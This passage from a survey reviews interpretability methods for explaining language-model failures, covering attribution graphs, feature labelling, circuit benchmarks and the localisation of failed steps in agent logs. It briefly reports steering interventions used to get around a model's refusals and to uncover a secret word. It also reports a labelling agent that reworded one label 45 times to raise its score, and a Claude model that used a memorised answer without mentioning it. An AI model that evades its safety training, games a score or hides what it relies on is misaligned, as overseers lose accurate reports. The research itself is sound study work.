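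The interventions partly address this concern. Switching the intermediate group off lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling it raised that probability. Both effects also appeared on questions the model had answered wrongly. A weak intermediate step may have contributed to those errors, although raising the probability of the correct answer doesn't necessarily make the model give it.

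The final clean-up is the riskiest step for explaining failures. GPT-5 mini follows instructions to drop groups without a clear connection to the prompt's reasoning or the predicted output, which makes the graph of a correct answer easier to read. But if an irrelevant word caused a failure, the group for that word is the explanation, and the clean-up might remove it. The instructions make an exception for groups that compete with the answer, such as the wrong language in a question about languages, but this exception would not cover a group for "office" in the Sydney prompt.

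Automated annotation also makes it practical to search many graphs for interesting ones without knowing in advance what they will show. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs for snippets from Wikipedia, had GPT-5.4 rate them, read the top ten themselves, and found two interesting. In one, the snippet ended with a highway that "begins to follow the North", and the model continued with "Fork". Many features for rivers were active although the snippet hadn't mentioned water, and a longer sample from the model named the North Fork of the Flathead River. Patel and colleagues think the model may have been planning ahead. It may also simply associate "North Fork" with rivers, and they didn't intervene on those features to find out. Raters could search a large collection of failures for recurring causes in the same way.

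### Testing the units on new prompts

A description of a unit based on texts that strongly activate it may not match what the unit does in the graph under study. Birardi's method, probe prompting, therefore tests the units on new prompts. For the Dallas question, a language model suggests concepts such as Dallas, Texas and "capital", and a person approves the list. Each concept then gets a short probe prompt, such as "A city in Texas, USA is Dallas."

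Fixed rules sort the features by how they respond to the probes. A feature that is consistently most active on "Dallas" joins a "Dallas" group. A feature that is usually most active on a word like "is", just before a particular answer, gets a label of the form "say X". Features whose activity is spread over a whole phrase are classed as relationships. The rules can be inspected, and the same responses always lead to the same label.

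One feature had been automatically labeled "AssemblyCulture", but the probes suggested a link to Texas. One of the texts that activated the feature most strongly was a Texas government document that mentioned Austin. However, the method found no valid groups when a French question was paired with English probes.

The first version of probe prompting relied on correlations. When Birardi changed the city in a prompt, about 64% of the features still behaved as their labels implied, but he hadn't intervened on any of them. Birardi and Paulo added 45,596 interventions that swap one entity for another in Gemma-2 2B in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*. The labelled groups steered the model as predicted in all four factual domains they tested. These interventions are much better evidence for the labels, but all four domains involve short factual prompts. An agent's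 12,000-token input contains far more concepts, and the probes might not include the one that caused the failure.

### Relying less on the explainer model

Most of these systems use one language model to explain another. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) object that this replaces one black box with another, whose descriptions depend on its instructions and the texts it receives. They propose two methods that rely more on calculation.

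The first, WeightLens, describes a transcoder feature from the trained weights alone. This is possible because the direct part of the connection between two features is the same for every prompt. WeightLens compares a feature with the starting vector of every token in the vocabulary and keeps the tokens with unusually strong connections. It adds the tokens that describe strongly connected features in earlier layers. Then it runs each candidate token through the model on its own and discards any that don't activate the feature. The remaining tokens serve as the description, so no language model is needed to write one.

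For features that respond to particular words, these descriptions were as good as or better than those from the usual methods. Features that depend on context need a different method, because no single token activates them reliably. CircuitLens, the second method, takes 100 texts that activate a feature to varying degrees. For each text, it calculates which earlier words activated the feature, and through which attention heads, then hides the other words. It can also mark the later words that the feature helped to produce.

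Some features respond to several unrelated things, so CircuitLens first groups texts in which mostly the same features and attention heads caused the feature's activity. A language model describes each group and then combines the descriptions. One feature, for example, was active on references to something the text had already mentioned. A list of highly active words would hardly reveal this, since the words can be anything.

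CircuitLens still needs a language model to put the pattern into words, but the model no longer has to find the pattern in a full page of text. Golimblevskaia and colleagues also use a language model to judge the quality of the descriptions. Both methods describe single features in general, so someone explaining a failure would still have to group the features and work out what they did on the prompt where the model failed.

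### An agent that walks the graph

All these systems produce labels for a person to read. *Circuit Oracle* (Tan, Kabir and colleagues, 2026) automates the reading too, using a group of language-model agents that answer plain-language questions such as "Is this prediction driven by spurious features?" The agents can request parts of the graph, follow connections over several steps, and use other tools, such as one that steers features.

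For the Sydney failure, such an agent might start at the logit of "Sydney" and find which features contributed most to it. If one of them was a feature for Sydney at the last position, the agent would look for what had activated it, which might be the words "Sydney office". It could then suppress the features on those words and check whether "Canberra" overtakes "Sydney". This is close to what a human analyst does, and the agent can skip labelling units that are irrelevant to the question.

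The agents are existing language models without any extra training. To set up a new task, a user writes instructions and chooses the tools, which Tan, Kabir and colleagues call a skill. They tested three tasks and compared each with methods designed for that task that don't use an attribution graph:

| Task | What the system has to do |
|---|---|
| Spurious features | Find out whether a probe relies on an irrelevant property of the text |
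| Hidden knowledge | Discover a word that a model has learned to keep secret |
| Safety training | Test whether interventions can get around a model's refusals |

Circuit Oracle did about as well as the specialised methods or better on all three tasks. Because it is a general system, a developer could use it on a new question without designing a new method. The first task is also close to explaining failures, since reliance on an irrelevant property is often suspected as the cause of a failure.

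But the tasks have short, definite answers, and an agent may reach the right answer for the wrong reasons, which makes such systems difficult to score. The comparison also doesn't isolate the value of the graph. The agents are capable language models that can reason about the task from its text and use steering tools, and the specialised methods may be able to do neither. Measuring the graph's contribution would require running the same agents with everything except the graph.

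### Do the written explanations help readers?

In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, Eidt and Feldhus (2026) tested written explanations of attribution graphs on people. ELIA is a web application that analyses OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. It shows heatmaps of the prompt, a comparison between the prompt and known types of task, and circuit graphs. A second model, which processes both images and text, receives a picture of each result with a summary of the main numbers and writes an explanation for non-experts.

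For the prompt "The capital of France is", the explanation of the circuit graph describes features for articles and countries in the early layers and for geographical knowledge in the late layers. This is easy to follow, but it would fit almost any question about a country. It doesn't identify which step led to "Paris", so it would be of little help in explaining a wrong answer such as "Lyon".

ELIA also breaks each explanation into separate claims and checks them against the data. For the overview of the circuit graph, 45 of 46 claims (98%) passed, compared with 87% to 92% for the three kinds of heatmap. The check can catch a wrong layer number or an invented connection, but it can't show that the graph describes OLMo-2 accurately. The model that wrote the explanations also checks some of the vaguer claims, although under strict rules.

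Eighteen computer science undergraduates used the application for about an hour. They rated the circuit and task-type pages higher than the heatmap page, and several found the heatmap confusing. They also answered three multiple-choice questions about each page. Students classed as experts on language models answered 100% correctly, those with intermediate experience 98% and novices 95%. Prior experience did not correlate significantly with the score (correlation 0.30, p-value 0.23). Eidt and Feldhus conclude that the system helped reduce the barriers for beginners.

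The scores don't support this conclusion well. A score of 95% on nine questions means that the average novice got about half a question wrong, so the test was too easy to reveal much of a difference. A sample of 18 is also too small to rule out a difference, and the observed correlation favours the more experienced students. Most importantly, every student had the written explanations. Testing whether the text helped would have required some students to answer the same questions with only the graph.

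## How can an explanation be checked, and how reliable do these explanations prove?

The students who used ELIA could follow its explanations, but a clear explanation can still be wrong about the model. Suppose a system explains the Sydney failure by saying, "The mention of the Sydney office activated a Sydney feature, which outweighed the instruction." This is true only if the replacement model responds like the original, the graph contains what caused the answer, the label "Sydney" fits the feature, and the sentence follows from the graph. If each of these conditions held in 90% of cases, independently of the others, only about 66% of such explanations would meet all four.

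### Does the replacement model respond like the original?

The local replacement model's corrections make its output exactly match the original's, even if the transcoder is useless, so a better test is to change something in both models and compare the results. Ameisen and colleagues changed features in early layers, kept the attention weights frozen in both models, and measured how the later layers changed.

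One layer later, the changes in the original and replacement models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but their normalised squared difference was already about 0.4 (0 would be a perfect match). Over several layers, the directions gradually matched less well, and the sizes could differ greatly. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that normalisation causes the mismatch. The original model rescales its vectors before each layer, which can dampen a change, whereas the replacement model keeps the scale fixed.

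Larger transcoders had a lower reconstruction error, meaning they copied a layer's output more closely. But they were no better at copying how the network reacts to changes, and there were signs that they were slightly worse. Reconstruction error alone (11.5% in the research model and 21.7% in Haiku) is therefore a poor guide to whether an explanation is right.

Ameisen and colleagues also ablated every feature in the graph on 20 prompts, recorded how much the activity of later features changed, and compared these changes with the influence that the graph assigned to each pair of features. The rank correlation was 0.72, which means that the features with the most influence in the graph usually had the largest real effects. That makes the graph a good way to choose which features to test. The correlation ignores signs, though, so it doesn't show whether the graph correctly predicts which features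 raise others and which lower them. It also includes direct connections, which an ablation with frozen attention confirms almost automatically.

On prompts that the original model got right, the uncorrected replacement model produced the same top token only half the time. The two models may agree even less often on prompts that the original model got wrong, as the scrambled malware request suggests.

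### Does the graph name the real causes?

A graph that people can read omits part of the full graph. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, meaning that readable nodes supplied 87% of the input to the nodes that mattered, and error nodes and discarded nodes supplied the rest. With the default pruning, the graph had 55 nodes and a score of 0.70.

The simplified diagrams of supernodes leave out still more, including necessary but "boring" parts such as features that mark a prompt as a maths problem. For this reason, Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't measure whether the diagrams are sufficient. Leaving out such features is reasonable when explaining a correct answer, but a weak "maths problem" feature could be the cause of a failure.

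*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, compares methods for finding circuits on four kinds of task: the familiar sentences about who receives an object, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions, and school science questions. Each method ranks the connections inside a model by importance. The benchmark keeps the top share $k$ of them as the circuit $C_k$ and replaces everything else with its activity on a different prompt. It then calculates $f(C_k)$, the share of the model's preference for the right answer that remains. This is the ratio that Arora and colleagues used to test sufficiency. A value of 1 means that the circuit has the same preference as the full model.

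Because the result depends on the size of the circuit, Mueller and colleagues combine many sizes into two scores:

$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk, \qquad \text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk$$

The circuit-model distance (CMD) is 0 if circuits of every size behave like the full model. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) rises as circuits favour the right answer more strongly, even when they favour it more than the full model does. A circuit can therefore get a high CPR by leaving out the parts that push towards a wrong answer. Those parts are needed to explain a failure, so CMD is more useful here.

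The table gives the CMD for several methods (lower is better). Attribution patching is the gradient approximation described earlier.

| Method | Object task, GPT-2 small | Object task, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 8B | Harder science questions, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
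| Attribution patching of connections | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| The same, with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Exact patching of connections | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |

Gradient methods find circuits that reproduce the model's behaviour almost perfectly on the simple tasks and less well on the science questions. Exact patching was too slow for the larger models and did badly on Qwen. Two possible reasons for the Qwen result are that Mueller and colleagues had to run it on fewer examples, and that testing each connection alone may not predict the effect of removing many together.

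They also trained a small model to use a known circuit, so they could check each method's answer directly. The best method identified the right connections with an AUC of 0.81. The integrated-gradients version from the table scored 0.71, and exact patching scored 0.28, worse than random (0.44). These scores come from a different model than those in the table, but they suggest that a circuit can reproduce the behaviour without being the one the model uses.

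A competition later in 2025 improved some of these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. Combining the rankings of four methods gave a CPR of 2.43 on GPT-2 small, compared with 1.85 for attribution patching with integrated gradients. CMD improved only slightly because the older methods already scored close to 0 on the simple tasks.

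Another team noticed that some connections favoured the right answer on some prompts and worked against it on others from the same task. They re-estimated the scores on repeated samples of prompts and dropped connections whose sign was unstable. Together with two other changes to how they chose connections, this matched or slightly improved on the best CMD in several cases, but it did worse on multiple-choice questions with Llama, where it gave 0.45 compared with 0.09 for plain attribution patching. Unstable signs matter for explaining failures because a circuit for the whole task may misdescribe or omit a connection that usually helps but hurts on the prompt where the model failed.

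A separate part of the benchmark tests whether a method can find where the model holds a quantity, such as the carry in an addition. In 17 + 25, the units add up to 12, so the carry is 1. A researcher replaces the part of the model's activity that supposedly holds the carry with its value from 30 + 47, where the carry is 0. If that part does hold the carry, the model should answer 32 instead of 42.

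Even the method that used the correct carry values to learn where to look produced the expected answer in only 66% of cases at Llama's best layer and 37% at Gemma-2 2B's. The models may not use a separate carry of this kind, which would fit the earlier evidence that they add with many overlapping rules. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than the plain numbers in the model's vectors, scoring 41% on the carry against 52% when averaged over Llama's layers. This doesn't settle the dispute about transcoders and MLP neurons, because the benchmark tested neither. A team in the later competition improved on these results by separating the quantities with non-linear methods.

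For this part of the benchmark, Mueller and colleagues removed every example that the model got wrong. They mention explaining failures as a possible extension. These figures therefore measure how well researchers can find the causes of correct answers. The causes of wrong answers may be harder to find.

### When another part takes over

Suppose two attention heads can each copy "Mary" to the end of a sentence, but the second does so only if the first is missing. In the original run, only the first head copied the name. If a researcher switches it off, the second takes over and the answer stays the same, so an accurate explanation that names only the first head would fail a comprehensiveness test.

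In *Causally Grounded Mechanistic Interpretability for LLMs with Faithful Natural-Language Explanations*, a study from a master's thesis, Mahale (2026) tested GPT-2 small on 50 sentences about who receives an object. Activation patching identified six attention heads that together accounted for 61.4% of the difference between the logits of the two names. The heads' sufficiency was 100%, but their comprehensiveness was only 22%, meaning that switching off all six left 78% of the logit difference in place on average.

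Mahale concludes that the model has backup mechanisms. Two of the six heads support this conclusion, since the study lists them as "backup" heads on the basis of earlier research. One head outside the six was important on 82% of the prompts with low comprehensiveness, but adding it to the explanation lowered the combined score from 36.0% to 34.4%.

The comparison with other heads makes the result less clear:

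| Heads named in the explanation | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Six chosen by activation patching | 100% | 22.0% |
| Six chosen by their attention weights | 16.7% | 26.6% |
| Six chosen at random | 46.7% | 28.8% |

Switching off random heads did at least as much damage as switching off the six supposedly important ones. This could happen if the model has backups for those six but not for other heads, but the study didn't check whether any head became more active when the six were off, which would be direct evidence of a backup.

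The 100% sufficiency score is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Mahale calculated it by adding up the six heads' separate contributions and dividing by the original logit difference, not by running those heads on their own. The score was exactly 100% on every prompt, which suggests that the calculation capped it.

If ablating features doesn't change the model's answer, those features may still have contributed to it, because a backup can take over when they are removed. For example, if the model still answers "Sydney" without the features for "Sydney office", suppressing possible backups as well can show whether another part took over. Removing "Sydney office" from the prompt can also show this, because it takes the information away from every part that might have used it.

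### When several circuits fit

An explanation may not be unique even if it passes every test. The logical operation XOR ("one or the other, but not both") shows why. It returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could compute it in at least two ways:

| Inputs | "At least one" | "Not both" | Output if both are 1 | "Only the first" | "Only the second" | Output if either is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
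| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | **0** | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | **1** | 0 | 1 | **1** |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | **1** | 1 | 0 | **1** |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 | **0** |

Both methods always give the same outputs, so the outputs don't show which one the network uses. But the two accounts explain errors differently. If the network returns 1 for the inputs 1 and 1, the error is in the "not both" step according to the first account. The second account has no such step, so the error must be that "only the first" or "only the second" was active when it shouldn't have been.

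Looking inside a network may not identify a single explanation of its behavior. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on a network small enough to check every possible circuit, with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 ways to assign logical steps to its neurons that were consistent with the neurons' activity.

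They also worked in the other direction, starting with two different algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's steps. As in the carry experiment, they tested each match by intervention. They replaced a step's value in the algorithm and the matching activity in the network, then checked that both gave the same output. Both algorithms passed perfectly, each in several places in the network, so even a perfect score on an intervention test doesn't guarantee that there is only one explanation.

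XOR has only four possible inputs, which leaves many explanations open. A language model's behaviour on thousands of prompts would rule out more of them, but the model also has vastly more units from which to build alternatives. The result shows that the usual criteria can't guarantee a unique explanation, but not how often researchers studying a language model have chosen the wrong one.

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. One could instead accept any explanation that lets people predict or control the model. This is sensible for a developer as long as the competing explanations imply the same repair. If one implies strengthening "not both" and another implies suppressing "only the first", trying both repairs on new inputs is more useful than running another test that both explanations would pass.

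### Do the labels fit the units?

ADAG checks descriptions of units with simulation scoring. A language model predicts a unit's activity from its description, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activity. A high score still leaves important questions open.

Suppose a unit has the label "cities in Texas", and the test includes these four words (the numbers are invented):

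| Word | Predicted activity | Real activity |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 10 | 8 |
| Houston | 10 | 4 |
| Paris | 0 | 0 |
| mayor | 0 | 0 |

The correlation of 0.90 is high, but the label "cities in the United States" would lead to the same predictions and get the same score. Only a word like "Boston" could separate the two labels, and the test might not include one. The score also doesn't depend on how the unit affects the output. A unit could be active on Texan cities and lower the logit of "Austin", and the label would still score 0.90.

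Two simpler scores have similar limits. In detection scoring, a language model uses the label to predict which whole passages activate a unit. In fuzzing, it judges whether the words highlighted in a passage are the ones that activate it. Delphi is a software library that writes and scores labels in this way. In a 2026 report from the research programme SPAR, Parkhamchuk and Payne examined its labels for 50 features of Gemma-2 2B and judged 19 (38%) inadequate. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described the input although the feature was about the next word, two were factually wrong, and three were unclear or too long.

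They then built an agent that could test its own ideas. It could write new texts, check whether they activated the feature, steer the feature and revise the label. On 27 features, they compared its labels with Delphi's, which a model writes in one attempt, and with labels by human experts who had similar tools:

| Label written by | Detection | Fuzzing | Text similarity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
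| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi, in one attempt | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The experiments didn't improve the agent's scores, and the experts scored lowest. Parkhamchuk and Payne argue that the experts' labels were better but scored lower because they were precise. For example, Delphi's label "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5% on detection, while an expert's label that also covered "thus far" and "to date" scored 59%. The experts tried to account for weaker activity, which makes up more than 98% of the cases in which a feature is active and is much less tidy than the strongest examples. Such detailed labels are harder for a language model to apply.

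This is plausible, but the study has no independent measure of which labels were right. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the automated labels and also did the scoring, so the scores may favour its own way of describing things. On the third score, which compares numerical representations of texts, the experts were almost level with the others, so much of the gap seems to depend on how the labels are scored. Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that scores may also be low because many features have no clean meaning that a sentence could capture.

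With such a score as its goal, the agent stopped investigating one feature and reworded its label 45 times to gain two percentage points. It rarely used steering, because the results didn't improve its score. A simple script that tried several styles of label and kept the one with the highest score beat both the agent and Delphi.

Steering matters most for features that are mainly about the next word. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that 15% of the features they examined are of this kind. An expert labeled one of them as anticipating a word related to applications, and that label scored 55% on detection. Delphi's label described the text before that word and scored 85.5%. When a model fails, it produces the wrong next word, so the expert's label would probably be more useful despite its lower score.

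People also make mistakes when they rely on example texts. Ameisen and colleagues at first labelled one arithmetic feature as "the sum ends in 5". Only when they plotted its activity over all two-digit sums did it become clear that the feature responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. If a model got 37 + 48 wrong, someone relying on the first label would have suspected this feature, although it shouldn't be active on that problem.

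A feature can also be narrower than its label suggests. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completed with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature covered only some of the contexts. Someone testing the label "say 'during'" might suppress one of these features on a prompt where it is inactive, see no effect, and wrongly conclude that such features don't matter.

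### Does the written account come from the evidence?

A written explanation can be correct without depending on the graph, as with GPT-5 mini's "Texas" groups, because the model that wrote it may have used the prompt or its knowledge of published research. Scoring the text for style doesn't reveal this. Mahale gave written explanations up to 99% for "quality", but the score measured whether the text named specific heads, gave attention percentages, and mentioned the prediction and both names. One of these explanations attributed GPT-2's answer to a single head because it put 66.5% of its attention on "Mary", but that head accounted for only 17.4% of the effect in the patching experiment.

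A stricter approach is to compare an explanation with what human experts found. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, did this for six published circuits. Two of the circuits, from different models, identify who receives an object. The other four compare numbers, complete acronyms, recall an object's colour and track what is in each box. For each circuit, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 received 20 prompts and a list of the circuit's attention heads and MLP layers. It ran its own experiments, described what each part did, and sorted the parts into groups. GPT-5 then matched these descriptions to the published ones.

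The agent came fairly close to the experts but usually didn't match them completely. It made about 14 tool calls per part, including experiments, but on average it did no better than the same model answering in one attempt from a fixed set of results. Like Parkhamchuk and Payne's result, this could mean that the additional experiments don't help or that the scoring doesn't measure how they help. Haklay and colleagues found several reasons to distrust the scoring.

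The experts' descriptions were not always reliable. Published work describes one attention head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, as attending to the previous word, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. When the researchers checked 150 passages of general text, the previous word received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The description may still be right for the original task, but it isn't a full account of the head. Papers also sometimes describe the same head differently. Mahale lists head 0 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small as a backup, while Haklay and colleagues list it as one of the main heads that copy the name. Both rely on earlier work.

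Claude had also memorised one of the answers. When the researchers asked it about the GPT-2 circuit for the object task without giving it any experimental results, it listed the individual heads and their roles. The memorisation would have been easy to miss, because Claude never mentioned it during the analysis, mostly avoided the original paper's terminology and still made mistakes. For the task with boxes, Claude didn't recall the paper but could guess a similar mechanism from the task alone.

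The researchers mixed the real experimental results with randomly shuffled ones to test whether Claude used the experiments. Its descriptions became much less accurate only when more than 70% of the mixture was shuffled. Below that level, Claude may have relied on its memory, or it may have recognised the pattern despite the shuffled results. The drop above that level shows that memory alone doesn't explain its performance.

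Giving the explainer a scrambled graph is a good test for explanations of failures too. For the Sydney prompt, one could see whether the explainer still attributes the failure to the Sydney office. If it does, its explanation probably comes from the prompt rather than the graph. The explainer usually can't recall a published answer for a new failure, but it can often guess one.

Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that needs no expert answers. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging them should hardly change the model's output. They exchange separately the weights that determine *where* a head attends and those that determine *what* it copies. The distance between two heads is then

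$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2)=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{D_{\text{where}}}+\sqrt{D_{\text{what}}}\right)$$

where each $D$ measures how much the exchange changed the probabilities of the next token (the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if nothing changed). A good grouping puts heads with small distances together. The table gives the silhouette score, on its scale from −1 to 1, for the five circuits they tested in this way:

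| Task | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent, average | One attempt, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The experts' groups do better than random ones on every task, so the test measures something real. Within four of the five tasks, groupings with higher scores also tended to agree more with the experts. But even the experts' groups score low. Their groups may be imprecise, or heads with the same function may not be interchangeable across layers because they receive different vectors.

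The test also checks only the grouping, so heads that all suppress a name could form a perfect group even if they were mislabelled "copies a name". Finding this mistake requires using the description to predict what the model will do after a change to its internals or to the prompt.

### Checks for a failure explanation

An explanation of a particular failure should pass these checks:

- **Coverage of this prompt.** Report how much of the influence on the wrong token comes from error nodes. Average figures come largely from prompts that the model got right.
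- **An effect on the original model's output.** Change the suspected units in the original model and measure the gap between the target and contrast tokens. A change in the next feature along the path is almost guaranteed.
- **A random comparison.** Change the same number of randomly chosen units. In the GPT-2 study, ablating random heads did as much damage as ablating the selected ones.
- **Joint ablation.** If suppressing one route has no effect, suppress possible backups with it, or remove the suspected words from the prompt.
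- **A rival explanation.** Describe at least one other mechanism that would give the same wrong answer, and run a test on which the two differ. Both XOR algorithms passed the standard tests.
- **Labels tested in both directions.** Try texts on which the unit should be inactive, and steer it to see which words it promotes. High-scoring labels can be too broad or can miss the unit's effect on the next word.
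- **A scrambled graph.** Have the explainer write its account again from shuffled data. If the account stays the same, it probably came from the prompt or from memory.

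## How do language models explain failures from the text alone?

If an explainer writes the same account when its graph is scrambled, it is in effect explaining the failure from the text alone. Researchers can also ask for a text-only explanation directly, without a graph. An outside model can read a question and a wrong answer, or the log of an agent's run, and say what went wrong, or the model that failed can explain its own error.

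### From single diagnoses to an atlas of failures

*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai et al., 2026) describes a pipeline that diagnoses wrong answers across whole benchmarks. An analyst model receives the question, the wrong answer, the reference answer if there is one, and up to three correct answers from other models. It lists what a correct answer needs, checks the wrong answer against each item, and quotes the relevant passage as evidence. It then picks out the first major mistake, summarises it in a few sentences and gives it a short label.

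ErrorMap's second stage turns thousands of these labels into a taxonomy. A model reads the labels in batches, proposes up to 25 categories and revises them as more batches arrive. It then assigns each label to one category. Repeating this process within each category produces subcategories, down to a third level.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues built ErrorAtlas, a taxonomy of 17 error categories, from the failures of 83 models on 35 datasets covering mathematics, medicine, tables, code and tool use. They sampled about a tenth of each model's failures on each dataset, roughly 7,000 in all. The most common error was leaving out something the question required (15.6%), followed by misinterpreting the task (11.5%) and faulty logic (9.1%).

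This analysis took about 7,200 model calls and three hours, and its 83 models included closed ones such as Gemini and Claude. Anyone can read the results. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro made fewer calculation mistakes than 1.5 Flash and left fewer arguments incomplete, which a developer could act on without knowing what a transcoder is. By contrast, the benchmark study by Tan and colleagues ended up with 196 failures fit for attribution, from two small open models.

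### Do the labels name causes?

ErrorMap's validation relied mostly on another language model. That model was given the same material and the proposed diagnoses, and it accepted 91% of them. It also chose the assigned category over a random one in 92% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. Both tests measure whether a diagnosis fits the text, without changing anything to see whether the failure goes away, so a plausible but wrong cause would pass.

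The diagnoses also depend on the wording of the analyst's prompt. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reworded it and compared 100 pairs of labels by hand. In 45 pairs one label covered part of the other, in 30 the labels differed only in how specific they were, and in 25 they named different mistakes. The broad categories are more stable. A larger sample with a reworded prompt reproduced 88% of them, although a smaller sample with a smaller model reproduced only 52%.

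One of their examples shows the limits of diagnosing a failure from text. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite was asked to solve $a^3 + b^3 + c^3 = 2001$ in positive integers. Its working found all three solutions, the orderings of 10, 10 and 1, but its final answer gave only (1, 10, 10). The analyst's label, "Incomplete solution set", is accurate but doesn't explain why the model dropped two solutions it had written a few lines earlier. The model may have learned to end every maths answer with a single result, or the last ordering it checked may have had too little weight, and the text is consistent with both explanations.

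Likewise, the transcript of the Sydney failure would support any of its three possible causes. ErrorMap's instructions are to summarize the model's "thinking" rather than its technical execution, which makes overreach more likely. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues acknowledge that outputs give only a partial view of what happens inside a model, and that one mistake can reflect several underlying problems.

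Methods that work from text alone can still use experiments. The three edited prompts that separate the causes of the Sydney failure would run on any closed model, but ErrorMap doesn't include such a step.

### Finding the failed step in an agent's log

The most useful diagnosis of an agent's failure is often where in its log the mistake occurred. The Who&When benchmark contains 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Annotators marked the decisive step in each run, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed.

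The simplest way to find the step where a run went wrong is to give a model the whole log and ask it to name the step. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) proposed a more structured method. A model first links the steps that use each other's results. It then lists suspicious steps, traces where their information came from and what they affected, and chooses one. In one run, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, another agent overlooked *Demon Slayer* in the table at step 16, and the wrong count appeared at step 19. DeFA chose step 16, the same step the annotators had chosen.

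The table gives the range across three language models. The last two columns cover 300 of the 12,326 failed runs in *Who&When Pro*, a newer benchmark. It creates each failure by replaying the beginning of a successful run and then inserting a mistake, so the starting point of each failure is known.

| Method | Who&When, exact step | Who&When, within three steps | Pro, exact step | Pro, kind of failure |
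|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the whole log at once | 15–18% | 61–73% | 68–72% | 26–28% |
| DeFA | 49–53% | 69–72% | 76–80% | 34–41% |

On Who&When, the structured method is about three times as likely to name the exact step, but it has little advantage when answers within three steps count as correct. Rafi and Kim (2026) used a similar method in *FALAT* and found the exact step in 46.0% of runs from automatically generated systems, but in only 29.1% of runs from hand-built ones.

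Scores may be much higher on the newer benchmark partly because a mistake inserted into an otherwise successful run could stand out more than one an agent made naturally. Models were much worse at naming the kind of failure than at identifying the step where it occurred, but *VERSE* (2026), a study of coding agents, reports that reading a log identifies the kind of failure far more reliably than the step. The two studies use different categories and failures, so neither pattern is likely to hold for agents in general.

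### Would correcting the named step have helped?

Whether a step is decisive depends on what would have happened if it had been corrected, which a model that only reads the log has to predict. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a label based on a finished transcript can't distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely accompanies it. They propose restoring the agent's state mid-run, changing the suspected part of its history, and letting it continue.

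Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested such labels by restarting an agent many times from different points in its own failed runs. If $V(h_t)$ is the agent's chance of success when it continues from its history after step $t$, the loss at that step is

$$\Delta_t = V(h_{t-1}) - V(h_t)$$

Suppose a coding agent has a 60% chance of fixing a bug. At step 9 it adopts a wrong theory about the bug, and its chance of success falls to 5%. At step 14 a test fails, but the chance stays at 5%. A reader of the log would probably blame step 14, where the trouble becomes visible, even though the agent's chance fell at step 9.

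Shen and colleagues measured the agent's chance of success during 47 failed attempts to fix real software bugs, using an average of 331 continuations per attempt. They asked four recent OpenAI models to identify the first mistake in each attempt. Of the 188 answers, 26 reported no mistake, and only seven identified the decisive step. At 66% of the steps the models identified, the agent's measured chance of success didn't fall.

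Some of this could be noise, because many of the estimates rest on only 16 continuations. When the true chance of success is near 50%, the difference between two such estimates has a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points. But noise would not hide many large losses, and only 4 of the 95 distinct steps tested showed a loss of 20 points or more. A better objection is that many failures have no single decisive step. Most of the labels were on runs in which the agent's chance of success fell over several steps. *AgentRx* (2026) similarly used hand labels and found at least two failures in 68% of the runs of one multi-agent system.

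The models may also have answered their question correctly, because an agent can make a real mistake that it usually recovers from, and such a mistake would not lower its chance of success on average. This would help to explain why two of the models found a mistake in 8 out of 10 successful runs. A human annotator flagged only one of these ten, but half of the annotator's steps that the researchers tested showed no drop in the chance of success either. So part of the difficulty comes from working from the log, for humans as well as models.

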